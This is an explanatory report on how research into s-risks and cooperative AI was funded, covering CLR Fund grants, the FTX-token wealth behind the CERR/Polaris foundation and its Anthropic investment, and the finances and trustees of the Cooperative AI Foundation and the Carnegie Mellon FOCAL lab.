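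The fund gave Johannes Treutlein $144,579 for a master's degree in computer science at the University of Toronto. It first gave $95,596 for tuition and living costs, then $24,186 when the pandemic delayed his start, and in March 2022 another 30,010 Canadian dollars because the degree was taking longer than planned. He had left a successful career in music for mathematics and machine learning. The managers praised his academic record and noted that he had based his research plan on the learning-agents part of Clifton's agenda. They also wrote that he did not intend to make s-risks his main subject.

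In 2021 Treutlein co-wrote a paper with Clifton and four others on disagreement about norms as an obstacle to cooperative AI. Two workshops at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, accepted it. Among the five, this is the most direct link between a grant and the agenda, although most of his co-authors worked at CLR and might have written the paper without him.

Nisan Stiennon received $81,000 in May 2021 to spend a year on theory instead of working in industry. He wanted to prove theorems about what it means for two agents to cooperate when each can read the other's code. The managers considered this question central to CLR's agenda because they wanted any two agents that try to cooperate with each other to succeed reliably. They were unsure whether his methods were ideal, and they had judged his ability from his CV, a reference and one conversation with a CLR staff member.

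By the end of the year, CLR had listed one publication from the grant, an essay on higher-order game theory on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The grant still had several months to run, so this is not a fair measure of its total output.

In October 2019 the philosopher Arif Ahmed received £66,000 (then $81,503), which released him from teaching at Cambridge for a year so that he could work on evidential decision theory and write another book about it. The managers hoped that more philosophers would take the theory seriously and that it might one day help AI systems reach cooperative outcomes. They were uncertain whether anybody would apply the work to AI safety. They also wanted practice at giving money to academics.

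In 2020, Ahmed published two articles on the theory in *Mind*, a leading philosophy journal. By academic standards they are the most solid of the five results, but the furthest from any actual AI system. It is unclear how much of them he had written before his teaching stopped.

The managers also misjudged applicants at times. In 2019 four applicants asked for $75,000 to model how countries or companies might cooperate to avoid a dangerous technology race. Reviewers doubted that the modelling method would be useful, and the managers thought the team did not respond productively to criticism. They gave $20,000 and encouraged the four to consider other topics. One of the four, Paolo Bova, later co-wrote the Cooperative AI Foundation's 2025 report.

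### Grants to former colleagues

The fund disclosed a conflict of interest in two grants, to Treutlein and Tobias Pulver, who had both worked for CLR. In each case, two of the three managers had worked with the applicant and were confident in their assessment, and the third was also in favour. Pulver received $65,397, mostly for a master's degree in Zurich that would help him move into AI governance.

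Both times, the managers used the same words to address the conflict of interest. They said they had considered it carefully and were confident enough in their judgement to go ahead. They added that grants within their existing network were particularly cost-effective for them to make, but that they were spending time getting to know many other potential grantees.

This reply is partly convincing. Knowing somebody's work for years is better evidence than a CV and one conversation, and few other people wanted to study the subject. But the third manager's agreement was a weak safeguard, because the two who knew the applicant already had a majority. If former colleagues had been required to abstain, only one manager would have been left to decide, so the fund would have needed outside reviewers, as it had for the technology-race project.

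The fund also mentioned that Kaj Sotala, who got $50,083 to study the mind as a collection of interacting parts, was a former employee, and explained that a grant suited him better than a job because his research differed from CLR's priorities. The fund did not mention any past employment in its published reasons for Oesterheld's grant, but he had developed some of the ideas behind safe Pareto improvements while working at the Foundational Research Institute, CLR's predecessor. Baumann, one of the four managers listed for the grant, had worked with Oesterheld on surrogate goals and served with him on EAF's board. Together the four former employees received about $360,000, or 22 per cent of everything the fund has given.

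The agenda in turn drew on work by people connected to the fund. Clifton credited writings by Gloor, Daniel Kokotajlo, Oesterheld and Treutlein as the basis for several parts of it. Gloor was a manager of the fund at the time, and the other three received grants from it. Some grantees also went on to work at CLR. The fund paid $27,450 in 2018 to free Kokotajlo from teaching during his doctorate, and CLR hired him in 2020. It gave $83,343 to Anthony DiGiovanni, a statistics student at Michigan, and the Center on Long-Term Risk (2023) later listed him in Clifton's research group.

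The ban on grants to CLR does not cover such cases, and it does not clearly address joint work. In 2024, before Niels Warncke and Dylan Xu joined CLR as fellows, the fund paid them £3,200 and $3,000 respectively for projects with CLR staff. The money went to the two men rather than to CLR, but it funded work that CLR's researchers were also doing.

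## A foundation built on exchange tokens, 2019–2023

By late 2020 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) was helping to direct a much larger pool of money than its own fund. Its *Fundraiser 2020* (2020) introduced the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR), a new foundation with about $45 million, all committed to reducing s-risks. That is about 27 times the total the CLR Fund has given away since 2018. Most of CERR's wealth originated in one man's pay at a cryptocurrency exchange.

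### Salary turned into tokens

Ruairi Donnelly had been on EAF's board for about a year when he joined Alameda Research, a cryptocurrency trading firm, in 2017. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was also interested in effective altruism. In 2019 Bankman-Fried launched FTX, an exchange where customers could trade and store cryptocurrencies, and Donnelly became its chief of staff.

FTX created its own token, FTT, for use on the exchange, and offered it to early employees for 5 cents each a few weeks before the public could buy it. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Former FTX Executive’s Charity Generated Profits From Insider Token Prices* summarises a February 2023 report on Donnelly's use of this offer by WSJ Pro Bankruptcy, a Wall Street Journal news service. Donnelly's lawyer, Jason Halperin, told the Journal that his client had asked FTX to exchange $562,000 of his salary for FTT. At 5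 cents each, that bought 11.24 million tokens. At Donnelly's request, FTX sent them as a grant to the charity he had co-founded, according to the charity's financial statements.

When public trading opened at $1, the same tokens were worth $11.24 million. The salary Donnelly had given up made up 5 per cent of that, and the rest came from the gap between the employee price and the opening price.

CERR couldn't have sold all 11 million of its tokens at once without pushing down the price, because the token was brand new. It sold some in 2019 and 2020, while Donnelly still worked at FTX, and made millions of dollars. It is unclear how many it sold and at what prices. By selling those tokens early, CERR missed the enormous price rise that followed but also avoided the crash.

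According to CryptoPotato, a crypto news site that also summarised the Journal's report, Donnelly left FTX and Alameda later in 2020 to spend more time on the foundation. FTX went bankrupt about two years later. Halperin said that Donnelly had intended to donate part of his income since starting at Alameda. This was the kind of giving EAF hoped for from people in well-paid careers, but on a far larger scale, whether or not EAF influenced his choice of job.

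A colleague at FTX and Alameda also gave CERR tokens worth $30,000. That would be 600,000 tokens at the employee price but only 30,000 at the opening price, so it is hard to tell how much this second gift later added.

### The board and CLR's advice

CERR entered the Basel commercial register on 18 September 2019, according to the Swiss company-data site Moneyhouse. It is legally an association, though people usually call it a foundation. A Swiss association answers to its members, whereas a public authority supervises a Swiss charitable foundation. CERR's members can vote out its officers, but the register lists only the officers, so outsiders cannot see who the members are.

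Donnelly was president and David Althaus vice-president. The other two board members were Daniel Kestenholz and Jonas Vollmer, who also belonged to the management. The foundation's *Transparency* page (2021) names the same four. Balfina Revision, a Basel firm, had been the auditor since October 2020. Two people with signing rights had to sign together, and by June 2023 those with signing rights also included Adrian Hutter and Stefan Huber. Huber is probably the Stefan Huber who was one of the four founders of Raising for Effective Giving, the poker players' charity project.

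All of them except Kestenholz came from EAF's board or management. CERR was a new legal entity with new money, but its leaders already shared the circle's view of what the money should achieve.

Its stated purpose is much broader than that view. The association exists to improve the quality of life of future generations as much as possible, mainly by supporting research on how to avoid technological risks. The purpose clause lists AI, decision and game theory, research on how to set priorities, moral philosophy, population ethics, and peace and conflict studies. It doesn't mention suffering, so CLR's fundraising page is a clearer guide to what CERR was for at the time. Several of the listed topics overlap closely with CLR's research agenda, but the wording also let the board move to other topics without amending the statutes.

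In late 2020 CLR announced that it would start recommending grants for CERR to make. This gave CLR a say in how to spend a sum about 25 times its own 2021 budget. The arrangement had advantages for CERR, which had few people of its own and, like the CLR Fund, few outside experts to draw on.

It also gave some people roles at both the foundation and an organization it funded. Vollmer was a trustee of CLR in December 2021 while he was on CERR's board, and the current EA Forum entry on the foundation lists CLR among its past grantees. The CLR Fund's managers are not allowed to give money to CLR, but CERR can't have had the same rule. It is unclear whether Vollmer stepped aside when grants to CLR came up, or how often the board turned down CLR's recommendations. CLR's influence over the money was probably considerable, but outsiders can't measure it without that information.

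CLR asked the public for $550,000, with a stretch goal of $1.5 million, on the same page that announced CERR's $45 million. CERR could have paid the larger sum with about 3 per cent of its assets. CLR may have wanted to avoid relying on a single funder, which would have been sensible given what happened next.

### From $45 million to $550 million and down again

The foundation's published wealth grew twelvefold in less than a year, then fell by almost two thirds over the next ten months. The 2021 and 2022 figures come from old versions of the foundation's EA Forum (2021) entry, which volunteers can edit. The editor cited CERR's own transparency page, so the 2021 figures probably came from the foundation itself.

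As a rough test, the last column of the table shows what one FTT token would have had to be worth if CERR had kept all 11.24 million of Donnelly's tokens and owned nothing else. CERR had sold some tokens and held other assets, so these are not actual prices.

| Date | Reported wealth | Source | Implied value per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening of trading | $11.2 million (Donnelly's tokens only) | Calculated from the opening price | $1 |
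| Late 2020 | About $45 million | Center on Long-Term Risk | $4 |
| Late May 2021 | About $350 million, mostly illiquid | EA Forum | $31 |
| September 2021 | About $550 million, mostly illiquid | EA Forum | $49 |
| July 2022 | About $200 million | EA Forum | $18 |
| February 2023 | About $150 million, of which about $30 million stuck on FTX | CryptoPotato, from the Journal | Not useful after FTX's collapse |

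The 2021 figures are for equity (assets minus debts), while the July 2022 figure is for assets. If CERR booked the grants it had promised as debts, the two measures would differ by several million dollars, too little to change the pattern.

The EA Forum entry gives no reasons for the changes. The first jump, of about $305 million between late 2020 and May 2021, can't have come from the investments in AI companies that CERR was beginning to make. Buying shares only swaps cash for something of the same value, and shares bought that spring had barely had time to rise. CERR must have received large new gifts, or something it already owned must have become far more valuable. A rise in the value of its existing assets is more likely, because people familiar with the matter told the Journal that most of the foundation's wealth came from Donnelly's tokens, and crypto prices in general rose steeply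 in those months.

The same explanation accounts for the rise to $550 million by September 2021 and for the label "mostly illiquid", which means CERR couldn't quickly sell most of its holdings at their stated value. A large holding in one exchange's token would be hard to sell without lowering the price, and shares in a young private company are hard to sell at all. CERR was therefore never able to spend $550 million, which was what its holdings would have fetched if they had all sold at the latest price.

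By July 2022 the total was $350 million lower. Crypto prices had dropped sharply in the first half of the year, which probably caused most of the fall. Spending explains little of it. The $15 million CERR had announced for CAIF and the $3 million for Carnegie Mellon University would cover only about 5 per cent, even if both had been paid in full at once. The most important missing figure is how much of the total was still in FTT, because that determined how much the foundation lost four months later.

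The founding grants look more or less generous depending on when CERR's holdings are measured. The $15 million promised in early May 2021 was a third of what CERR owned at the end of 2020, but only about 4 per cent of what it owned at the end of May. The $3 million promised in September was about 0.5 per cent of its equity.

### Shares in Anthropic

In 2021 CERR invested in Anthropic, an AI company that Dario and Daniela Amodei had founded early that year and that now makes the Claude models. On 28 May Anthropic (2021) announced a $124 million Series A, a start-up's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Jaan Tallinn led the round, and the four other investors the company named included CERR and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for Open Philanthropy. The people behind three of the funders in this report therefore invested in the same company within weeks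 of CERR's promise to CAIF.

Anthropic raised much more in its next round, the $580 million Series B, which Bankman-Fried led. The company named five other participants, including CERR, Tallinn, and two members of Bankman-Fried's inner circle, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh.

Neither announcement gives CERR's share, but the totals set an upper limit on it. Axios' *FTX may be able to repay all customers and creditors* (2024) puts Bankman-Fried's investment at $500 million, made when Anthropic was valued at $3.4 billion. If all of that went into Series B, CERR and the other four investors contributed at most $80 million between them. CERR must have invested less than that unless the other four invested almost nothing. Even $80 million would have bought less than 2.5 per cent of the company.

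These shares were probably a good investment. Axios estimated in February 2024 that Bankman-Fried's stake could sell for well over $2 billion, more than four times what he had paid. Any Series B shares CERR had kept would have gained about as much, and its Series A shares presumably more. The EA Forum calls both rounds "past investments", which could mean that CERR made them in the past or that it has since sold the shares.

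A foundation that worries about AI conflict has some reasons to own part of an AI company. If AI advances quickly, the shares gain value just when research on its dangers is most urgent. Anthropic also told investors that it would work on making AI systems easier to steer and understand, and it was small enough that a few sympathetic shareholders might have had some influence.

But the money also helped a new company build more capable systems, since Series B paid for large-scale computing infrastructure. Anthropic might well become one of the rival companies in Torges's account of AI conflict. Owning shares also gives a funder a financial interest in a company its grantees may need to criticise. The announcements don't include CERR's reasons for investing, so it is unclear whether the board saw the shares as part of its mission or as a promising way to make money for later grants.

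### The frozen account

FTX filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, and customers could no longer withdraw what they kept there. One of these customers was Polaris Ventures, which had been CERR until that July and whose original fortune had come from FTX.

Press reports disagreed about how much was in the account, although they all relied on the same Journal article. The crypto news sites Coinlive and CryptoPotato wrote that Polaris had about $150 million in assets, of which about $30 million was stranded on FTX. The International Business Times reported that Polaris wanted to access about $150 million frozen on the exchange, almost certainly mistaking the foundation's total wealth for the contents of the account.

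CryptoSlate's *Former FTX exec’s charity seeks to claw back $30M in funds* gave the correct frozen sum but wrongly reported that selling the tokens at $1 each had brought the charity $150 million. Selling 11.24 million tokens at that price brings in $11.24 million.

CryptoSlate also reported that Polaris had filed a motion to unlock its account, and it quoted Halperin from a court filing of 14 February 2023. None of the other reports mentions a motion. The filing may never have existed, because Halperin's law firm attributes the same quotation to his interview with the Journal. The Journal's article came out on a Tuesday that February, and the 14th was a Tuesday.

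If the $30 million was real but out of reach, Polaris had about $120 million left. Donnelly was trying to sell the rights to the account at a steep discount. Fortune (2023) reported that month that claims against FTX were selling for about 13 to 20 cents on the dollar, which would have brought Polaris between $3.9 million and $6 million. Selling at that price meant losing at least $24 million, but it was still reasonable to consider because bankruptcies like this can take many years. Fortune cited Mt. Gox, a crypto exchange that failed in 2014, where some creditors were only then getting paid.

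In hindsight it would have been a bad deal. FTX's lawyers and accountants recovered far more than expected, helped by rising crypto prices and the Anthropic shares Bankman-Fried had bought. Hamilton (2024) reported on CoinDesk that FTX's plan offered most creditors 100 per cent of their claims plus interest. Under those terms a $30 million claim could have been paid in full, though that depended largely on whether the account held dollars or FTX's own token, which had become almost worthless.

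It is unclear whether Polaris sold its account or waited. Claims like this can be sold without the details becoming public. The hedge fund Galois Capital sold its FTX claim through an auction and wouldn't disclose the price or name the buyer because of a confidentiality agreement.

The frozen account was only part of what the collapse cost Polaris. Any FTT it still held elsewhere lost nearly all its value. The foundation's reported wealth fell by about $50 million between July 2022 and February 2023, but that figure combines losses on tokens, grants paid, and any change in the value of its shares. If the $150 million counted the frozen account at face value, Polaris could really expect closer to $125 million that February. CLR, which shared the foundation's priorities, also had a funding shortfall.

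### Whether the tokens were FTX's money

Earlier in February 2023, FTX's new managers had also written to politicians, campaign groups and others, asking for the return of contributions from FTX or its officers. The International Business Times quoted their warning that they could pursue whoever held the money next, and that giving it to a charity offered no protection.

So it mattered who had given the tokens to the foundation. If FTX had made the gift, its creditors might argue that the money should have stayed in the company. But if Donnelly had made it out of money FTX owed him, FTX had only paid a debt.

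Halperin, Donnelly's lawyer, took the second view. According to *Former FTX Executive's Charity Generated Profits From Employee Token Prices*, published by his firm, Mintz, he told the Journal that the tokens were Donnelly's unpaid wages and "were not FTX's funds". Mintz added that Donnelly had done nothing wrong and that nobody had accused him of misconduct. No accuser is named in the summaries of the Journal's report.

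The headline also changed. ABI's summary refers to profits from "insider token prices", while the later version says "employee token prices". The International Business Times corrected its headline to match the Journal's change. "Insider" could suggest that Donnelly had traded on secret information, but FTX reportedly made the same offer to other early employees.

Halperin's argument is strongest for the $562,000. If FTX owed Donnelly that salary, he could have taken it in cash and donated it, and nobody could call that FTX's money. The argument is weaker for the other 95 per cent of what the tokens were worth when trading opened. That value existed because FTX had sold the tokens to its staff at a twentieth of the price it was about to charge the public. A creditor could call the discount a gift from the company. Donnelly could answer that nobody knew what the public would pay, that the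 token might have failed, and that start-ups often pay early staff partly in cheap shares because of such uncertainty.

According to ABI, the foundation's accounts describe the tokens as a grant that FTX sent at Donnelly's request, which is consistent with either reading.

The new managers may have had little reason to pursue the question. The transfer happened about three years before the bankruptcy, and once creditors expected full repayment, suing a charity over it would have gained them little. No report has surfaced of a lawsuit against Polaris or a ruling on its account, but a settlement or small dispute could easily have gone unreported in a case with many thousands of claims.

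In January 2026 the bankruptcy court in Delaware ruled on a similar question for another employee, Ross Rheingans-Yoo, whom Bankman-Fried had recruited. It allowed him to send $650,000 of bonus pay to 1Day Sooner, a nonprofit with ties to effective altruism. According to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Trust to Appeal Over Ex-Employee’s Donation of Bonus Pay* (2026), the trust collecting money for FTX's creditors is appealing. The ruling supports the idea that employees can give away pay they have earned. But Rheingans-Yoo was claiming money that FTX had not yet paid him, while Polaris had received its tokens years before the bankruptcy and had already sold many of them.

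## The 2021 founding grants for cooperative AI

In May 2021, the Center for Emerging Risk Research (CERR) offered to fund a research programme proposed by Allan Dafoe, then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, and seven researchers at Google's AI company DeepMind. They had a first draft of their proposal in August 2019, a month before CERR entered the Basel register, so CERR can't have commissioned the idea.

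### What the researchers asked for

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) starts from situations in which several agents could all do better by working together. Examples range from driving on a motorway and scheduling a meeting to trade, peace and preparing for pandemics. The paper calls on AI researchers to help people and machines find ways to cooperate that benefit everyone involved.

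*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* also recommends a narrow, technical definition of the field, to keep "cooperative AI" from blurring into neighbouring labels such as aligned, trustworthy or beneficial AI. It suggests sorting problems by who is cooperating and by how far the parties' interests conflict. Two robots carrying a table share a goal, for instance, whereas a buyer and a seller both want a deal but disagree about the price.

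This definition specifies the type of problem but not how much is at stake. It covers both a program that finds a free hour for six busy people and one that stops two armies' AI systems from carrying out threats against each other. Jesse Clifton's agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), also from 2020, started with the second kind of case. A donor worried about s-risks could expect useful work from Dafoe's programme, but also much that had little to do with s-risks.

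The public appeal, *Cooperative AI: Machines must learn to find common ground*, appeared as a commentary in *Nature* on 4 May 2021. It argued that AI systems influence billions of people but understand them poorly. Self-driving vehicles, for example, are getting good at steering themselves but are still beginners at coordinating with other cars and with pedestrians. The commentary blamed "methodological individualism", the field's habit of studying agents mostly one at a time, in a passage that The Living Library's *Cooperative AI* reproduces.

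They asked for more research on games that require cooperation, on norms, and on tools and infrastructure that help people cooperate. According to the University of Waterloo, where one of them teaches, they also wanted AI researchers to work with psychologists, lawyers, historians, economists and political scientists.

Of the commentary's six authors, Dafoe, Yoram Bachrach, Kate Larson and Thore Graepel had also worked on the longer paper. The other two were Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and economics, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. Dafoe, Hadfield and Horvitz were about to become trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF), the charity that the commentary announced, so they would help decide who got money in the field they were making the case for. This is common when a field is new and has few experts.

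### The promise and its wording

The launch page of the Cooperative AI Foundation described a "forthcoming charitable entity" with an initial commitment of $15 million from CERR. The foundation's mission was to support research that would improve the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI systems "for the benefit of all of humanity". The page listed the three authors as prospective trustees, along with Dario Amodei, who had just co-founded Anthropic, and Ruairi Donnelly, whose FTX tokens had made CERR rich.

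CERR added a short statement describing itself as a Swiss nonprofit that supports research on "how to improve the quality of life of future generations", a phrase close to the purpose clause in its register entry. It endorsed CAIF's mission in CAIF's own words. Neither text mentions suffering or s-risks.

A few months earlier, CLR had described CERR's purpose more narrowly to its own supporters, telling them that all of CERR's money was committed to reducing s-risks. This aim was not secret, but a computer scientist who came to CAIF through *Nature* would not have learned of it from the launch page.

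The two descriptions overlap a lot. A war between AI systems would be terrible for humanity whether or not anyone gives suffering special weight, and Clifton had defended the research to a general audience on those grounds. But "humanity" leaves out animals and digital minds, which could make up most of the victims in an s-risk. Research that makes ordinary life a little better for everyone would also serve the public mission well while doing almost nothing about the worst outcomes.

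The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) later shortened the phrase to "for the benefit of all". It explains on its current page that not every advance in cooperative AI will be good for everyone, so it has to consider different perspectives and values. The phrase could also include non-human minds, but that is not the explanation CAIF gives.

The rest of that page is closer to the donors' concerns. CAIF prioritises improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would be unlikely without its support. It also warns that the ability to make binding commitments helps agents keep agreements but could also help them carry out "coercive threats", a worry Clifton had raised in his agenda. CAIF therefore favours "differential progress", meaning research that helps agents cooperate more than it helps them deceive, manipulate or overpower each other.

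CERR probably had good reasons to accept the broader wording. Researchers at DeepMind and Microsoft could support it without adopting an unusual moral view, and the charity could recruit applicants who had never heard of s-risks. But a trustee or grantee could also follow the mission faithfully while ignoring s-risks, the reason the donors had given the money.

CAIF's central term, cooperative intelligence, is still loosely defined. The charity describes it as the skills needed to promote cooperation between humans, machines or organisations, and adds that more research is needed to say what those skills are. Dafoe and his co-authors, who had asked for technical precision, might have objected to this.

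### How much CAIF received, and when

CAIF became a company on 30 June 2021, according to the Charity Commission's *Governing document* entry. The Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, registered it as a charity on 12 December 2022.

CAIF received its money in yearly instalments, and the most cash it has reported at a year's end is £3.96 million. The EA Forum calls the $15 million a grant that established the charity and an "endowment", a word CAIF has also used. These descriptions can give the impression that CAIF received all the money at the start. But CAIF never had an endowment, which is capital that the recipient owns and can live off.

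The table gives amounts in thousands of pounds. The first two rows come from the accounts that the Cooperative AI Foundation (2022) filed for its first eighteen months. The 2023 row comes from its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2023* (2023), and the last row from its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Some columns don't add up exactly because of rounding.

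| Period | Grant income recorded | Cash received (estimate) | Total spending | Grants awarded | Funds left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 to June 2022 | 414 | 414 | 292 | 242 | 127 |
| July to December 2022 | 2,424 | 161 | 92 | 13 | 2,459 |
| 2023 | 1,948 | 4,196 | 2,345 | 1,812 | 2,085 |
| 2024 | 2,360 | 2,334 | 1,732 | 1,028 | 2,721 |
| All | 7,146 | 7,105 | 4,461 | 3,094 | |

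The second and third columns differ because a charity records a grant when it becomes entitled to the money, which may arrive much later. At the end of 2022 CAIF was still waiting for about £2.26 million. The estimate subtracts what donors owed CAIF at the end of each period and adds what they owed it at the start. It assumes that these debts were grant instalments and that none of the money arrived before CAIF was entitled to it.

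On these figures, CAIF had received only about £574,000 (roughly $730,000, or 5 per cent of the $15 million) by the end of 2022, some twenty months after the announcement. It had £201,436 in the bank, and the foundation that owed it more than ten times that amount had just lost access to about $30 million on FTX.

The foundation, by then called Polaris Ventures, paid CAIF about £4.2 million ($5.3 million) in 2023, or about 4 per cent of what Polaris could realistically expect to own that February. The collapse of FTX may have made CAIF's trustees nervous, but the charity doesn't seem to have lost any of its promised money.

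In its 2023 report, CAIF described the funding as a four-year commitment of £8.95 million from Polaris. A year later, it described a four-year commitment of $11.4 million from Macroscopic Ventures, the foundation's newest name. These are almost certainly the same commitment, converted at about $1.27 to the pound.

The $11.4 million appears to be what remained of the original $15 million at the start of 2023, though CAIF doesn't explain how the two figures relate. It had recorded grants of £2.84 million before then, or $3.6 million at the same rate, and adding $11.4 million gives $15 million. If so, the four years run from 2023 to 2026 and the foundation is keeping its promise in full. The match is only approximate because the exchange rate moved during 2022, and CAIF didn't name the donors in its early accounts.

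The four years may instead have begun with the instalment of late 2022, in which case the two commitments would total only about $12 million. The $3 million shortfall equals CERR's direct gift to Carnegie Mellon University, which CERR may have counted towards the $15 million. No published document makes this connection, and the first reading accounts for the $15 million without that gift.

By the end of 2024, CAIF had recorded about $9 million from the foundation, or 60 per cent of the amount promised. It had awarded grants worth about $3.9 million, roughly a quarter of the figure announced in *Nature*. The rest of its spending went mostly on staff and events.

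### Spending and reserves

CAIF's yearly spending is uneven because it counts most grants in full when it offers them, even if it pays them over several years. In 2023, for example, it recorded £1.81 million in spending but ended the year with an unusually large £1.5 million in unpaid bills and advance income, most of it probably grants it had awarded but not yet paid.

CAIF started slowly. It had an average of two employees in its first year and three in the second half of 2022, when it spent less than £100,000. By 2024 it had six, and its staff costs were £381,545.

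In 2024, CAIF had more money for grants than suitable applications. It had expected to commit up to £1.57 million to new research that year if it received enough good proposals, but it funded only three of just over 350 applications, for a total of £657,000. It also set aside £278,142 for its first doctoral fellowships. The trustees concluded that they should describe the scope of their grants more precisely, and they introduced a two-stage process in which only the best applicants write a full proposal. The CLR Fund had been in the same position in 2019, on a much smaller scale.

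At the end of 2024, CAIF had reserves of £2.72 million after subtracting what it owed. The table below shows how long they would last at two rates of spending, with no further income and with the instalments still to come.

| Assumption about income | At 2024's spending (£1.73 million a year) | At 2023's spending (£2.35 million a year) |
|---|---|---|
| No further income | 19 months, to mid-2026 | 14 months, to early 2026 |
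| £2.2 million still to come (four years from 2022) | 34 months, to late 2027 | 25 months, to early 2027 |
| £4.6 million still to come (four years from 2023) | 51 months, to early 2029 | 38 months, to early 2028 |

The true dates are probably earlier, because CAIF planned to hire more researchers and a communications officer in 2025 and to fund more proposals. But it has begun to raise outside money, including for a joint call with much larger funders in 2026.

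CAIF aims to keep only three months of running costs in reserve, about £150,000, so by its own standard it was very well funded. It carelessly kept its reserves in cash rather than in interest-bearing accounts. It held about £3.8 million on average in 2024, which at 4 per cent interest would have earned around £150,000, enough for another doctoral fellowship or two every year.

CAIF's dependence on one donor is a larger weakness. Instalments from the foundation made up about 99 per cent of CAIF's income in both 2023 and 2024. If a disagreement led the foundation to stop paying, CAIF could continue only until its reserves ran out, whereas it could have carried on if it had owned a $15 million endowment.

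### The trustees

The five prospective trustees all took up their posts, with Dafoe as chair, and all five were still there at the end of 2024. They received no pay and claimed no expenses. Since then three of the five have left and three new trustees have joined:

- Amodei resigned on 1 March 2025.
- On 15 May 2025 Hadfield replaced Dafoe as chair, though Dafoe stayed on the board, and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, joined.
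- Donnelly resigned on 6 June 2025, and Jesse Clifton joined the same day.
- Graepel, a co-author of both founding texts, joined on 2 October 2025, according to OpenCharities' *Cooperative AI Foundation*.
- Horvitz left at some point after Clifton joined. Both are on one version of the Charity Commission's *Trustees* list, but CAIF's current page no longer names Horvitz.

CAIF reported the departures of Amodei and Donnelly without giving reasons. Clifton's replacement of Donnelly on 6 June is the easiest change to interpret. Clifton is now a grantmaking officer at Macroscopic Ventures, so one representative of the funder replaced another. The foundation has had a seat on the board from the beginning. It has only one vote in five, but Clifton also wrote the agenda on AI conflict, so he is better placed than Donnelly to judge whether a proposal would serve the donors' original purpose.

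The seat also gained some power. In 2023 the trustees decided on grants above £200,000 and left smaller ones to the staff. By the 2024 report the threshold had fallen to £50,000, so most of CAIF's research grants go to the board.

In both reports CAIF stated that it had no related-party transactions, meaning dealings with people or bodies closely tied to those who run the charity. This may seem surprising, since Donnelly had co-founded Polaris, which supplied nearly all the income. Whether Polaris counted as a related party depends on how much control he had over it, and its members could vote out its officers. The auditors gave a clean opinion, but CAIF could easily have named the link in the accounts.

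In 2021, Amodei was also in the unusual position of advising on how to spend CERR's grants while heading a company in which CERR had invested. CERR bought shares in Anthropic in the same month that it promised money to a charity with Amodei on its prospective board. Nothing suggests that either decision depended on the other.

### The laboratory at Carnegie Mellon

CAIF's first major grant went to the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL) at Carnegie Mellon University. CAIF promised $500,000 in its *Announcements* and said CERR would provide another $3 million. The lab's head is Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist who moved from Duke University and kept a part-time post in Oxford. Carnegie Mellon also reported the $3 million gift when it introduced him.

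The circle already knew Conitzer's work, including the 2020 paper on safe Pareto improvements that he wrote with Caspar Oesterheld. Funding a lab under him was therefore less risky for CERR than an open call to strangers.

FOCAL works on game theory for advanced AI agents. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2023) describes the failures he wants to prevent as "tragedies of algorithmic interaction", after the tragedy of the commons, in which people ruin a shared resource because each gains by taking a little more. The lab is especially interested in how AI systems differ from people, because those differences might help avoid such outcomes.

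The Cooperative AI Foundation says on its grant list that FOCAL studies how to avoid "catastrophic cooperation failure between AI systems", and dates the grant to 2021–2025. This research is much closer to CLR's interests than most of the *Nature* programme.

CAIF seems to have paid its $500,000 to Carnegie Mellon in two parts. It recorded £308,855 (about $392,000) for the university in 2023. The first part is probably included in the £241,779 of grants it recorded in the year to June 2022. CAIF's only other grant on the list from that time is £166,370 to a lab at Oxford, which leaves £75,409, or almost exactly $100,000 at the December 2021 exchange rate.

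A third gift came through Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give away part of their wealth. Kindora's *Founders Pledge*, a profile compiled from American tax filings, lists $1 million to Carnegie Mellon for FOCAL but doesn't name the original donor. It was probably Jaan Tallinn, because the lab has thanked in its papers his donor-advised fund at Founders Pledge, an account from which he recommends grants.

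These three gifts add up as follows:

| Route | Amount | Share of the known total |
|---|---|---|
| CERR, directly | $3,000,000 | 67% |
| CERR's money, through CAIF | $500,000 | 11% |
| Founders Pledge, probably from Tallinn | $1,000,000 | 22% |
| Total | $4,500,000 | 100% |

The Basel foundation therefore supplied $3.5 million of the $4.5 million, or 78 per cent. This counts CAIF's whole grant as the foundation's money, although about half a per cent of CAIF's income up to 2024 came from events. The $4.5 million leaves out any public research grants and whatever the university pays towards Conitzer's salary, so the foundation's share of the lab's full budget must be lower. It also leaves out the $100,000 that the CLR Fund gave Oesterheld for his doctorate, since that money went to him personally.

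CERR gave no public reason for sending most of the money directly. In 2021 CAIF had barely any staff and was not yet a charity, and a $3 million grant would have been more than five times its first-year income. A direct gift also did not need approval from CAIF's trustees.

CAIF's $500,000 was part of the $15 million, so it adds nothing further to the total for the founding grants. The commitments to CAIF and Carnegie Mellon total $18 million, or about $15 million if the foundation counted its gift to Carnegie Mellon as part of its commitment to CAIF.

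## What Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and small donors added, 2019–2025

Donors outside the circle also funded some of CLR's work. The first large outside grant came before the Basel foundation existed, in July 2019, when Open Philanthropy recommended $1 million over two years for research and general operations at EAF. EAF then housed CLR under its old name, the Foundational Research Institute. The grant's $500,000 a year was more than half of EAF's 2019 budget.

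In its grants database entry for the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering, but thought that such speculative, suffering-focused work needed careful communication and "could be counterproductive otherwise". It therefore "felt ambivalent about EAF's work to date", though it liked some projects without reservation. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to emphasise goals that people with different values share. Open Philanthropy classified the grant as support for the effective altruism community, not as AI research.

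The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which mainly advises Jaan Tallinn, later recommended more funding for CLR: $1,218,000 in its round for the second half of 2021, $1,327,000 in its round for the first half of 2023, and $200,000 in 2025. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Open Philanthropy, joined Tallinn as a donor to CLR through SFF.
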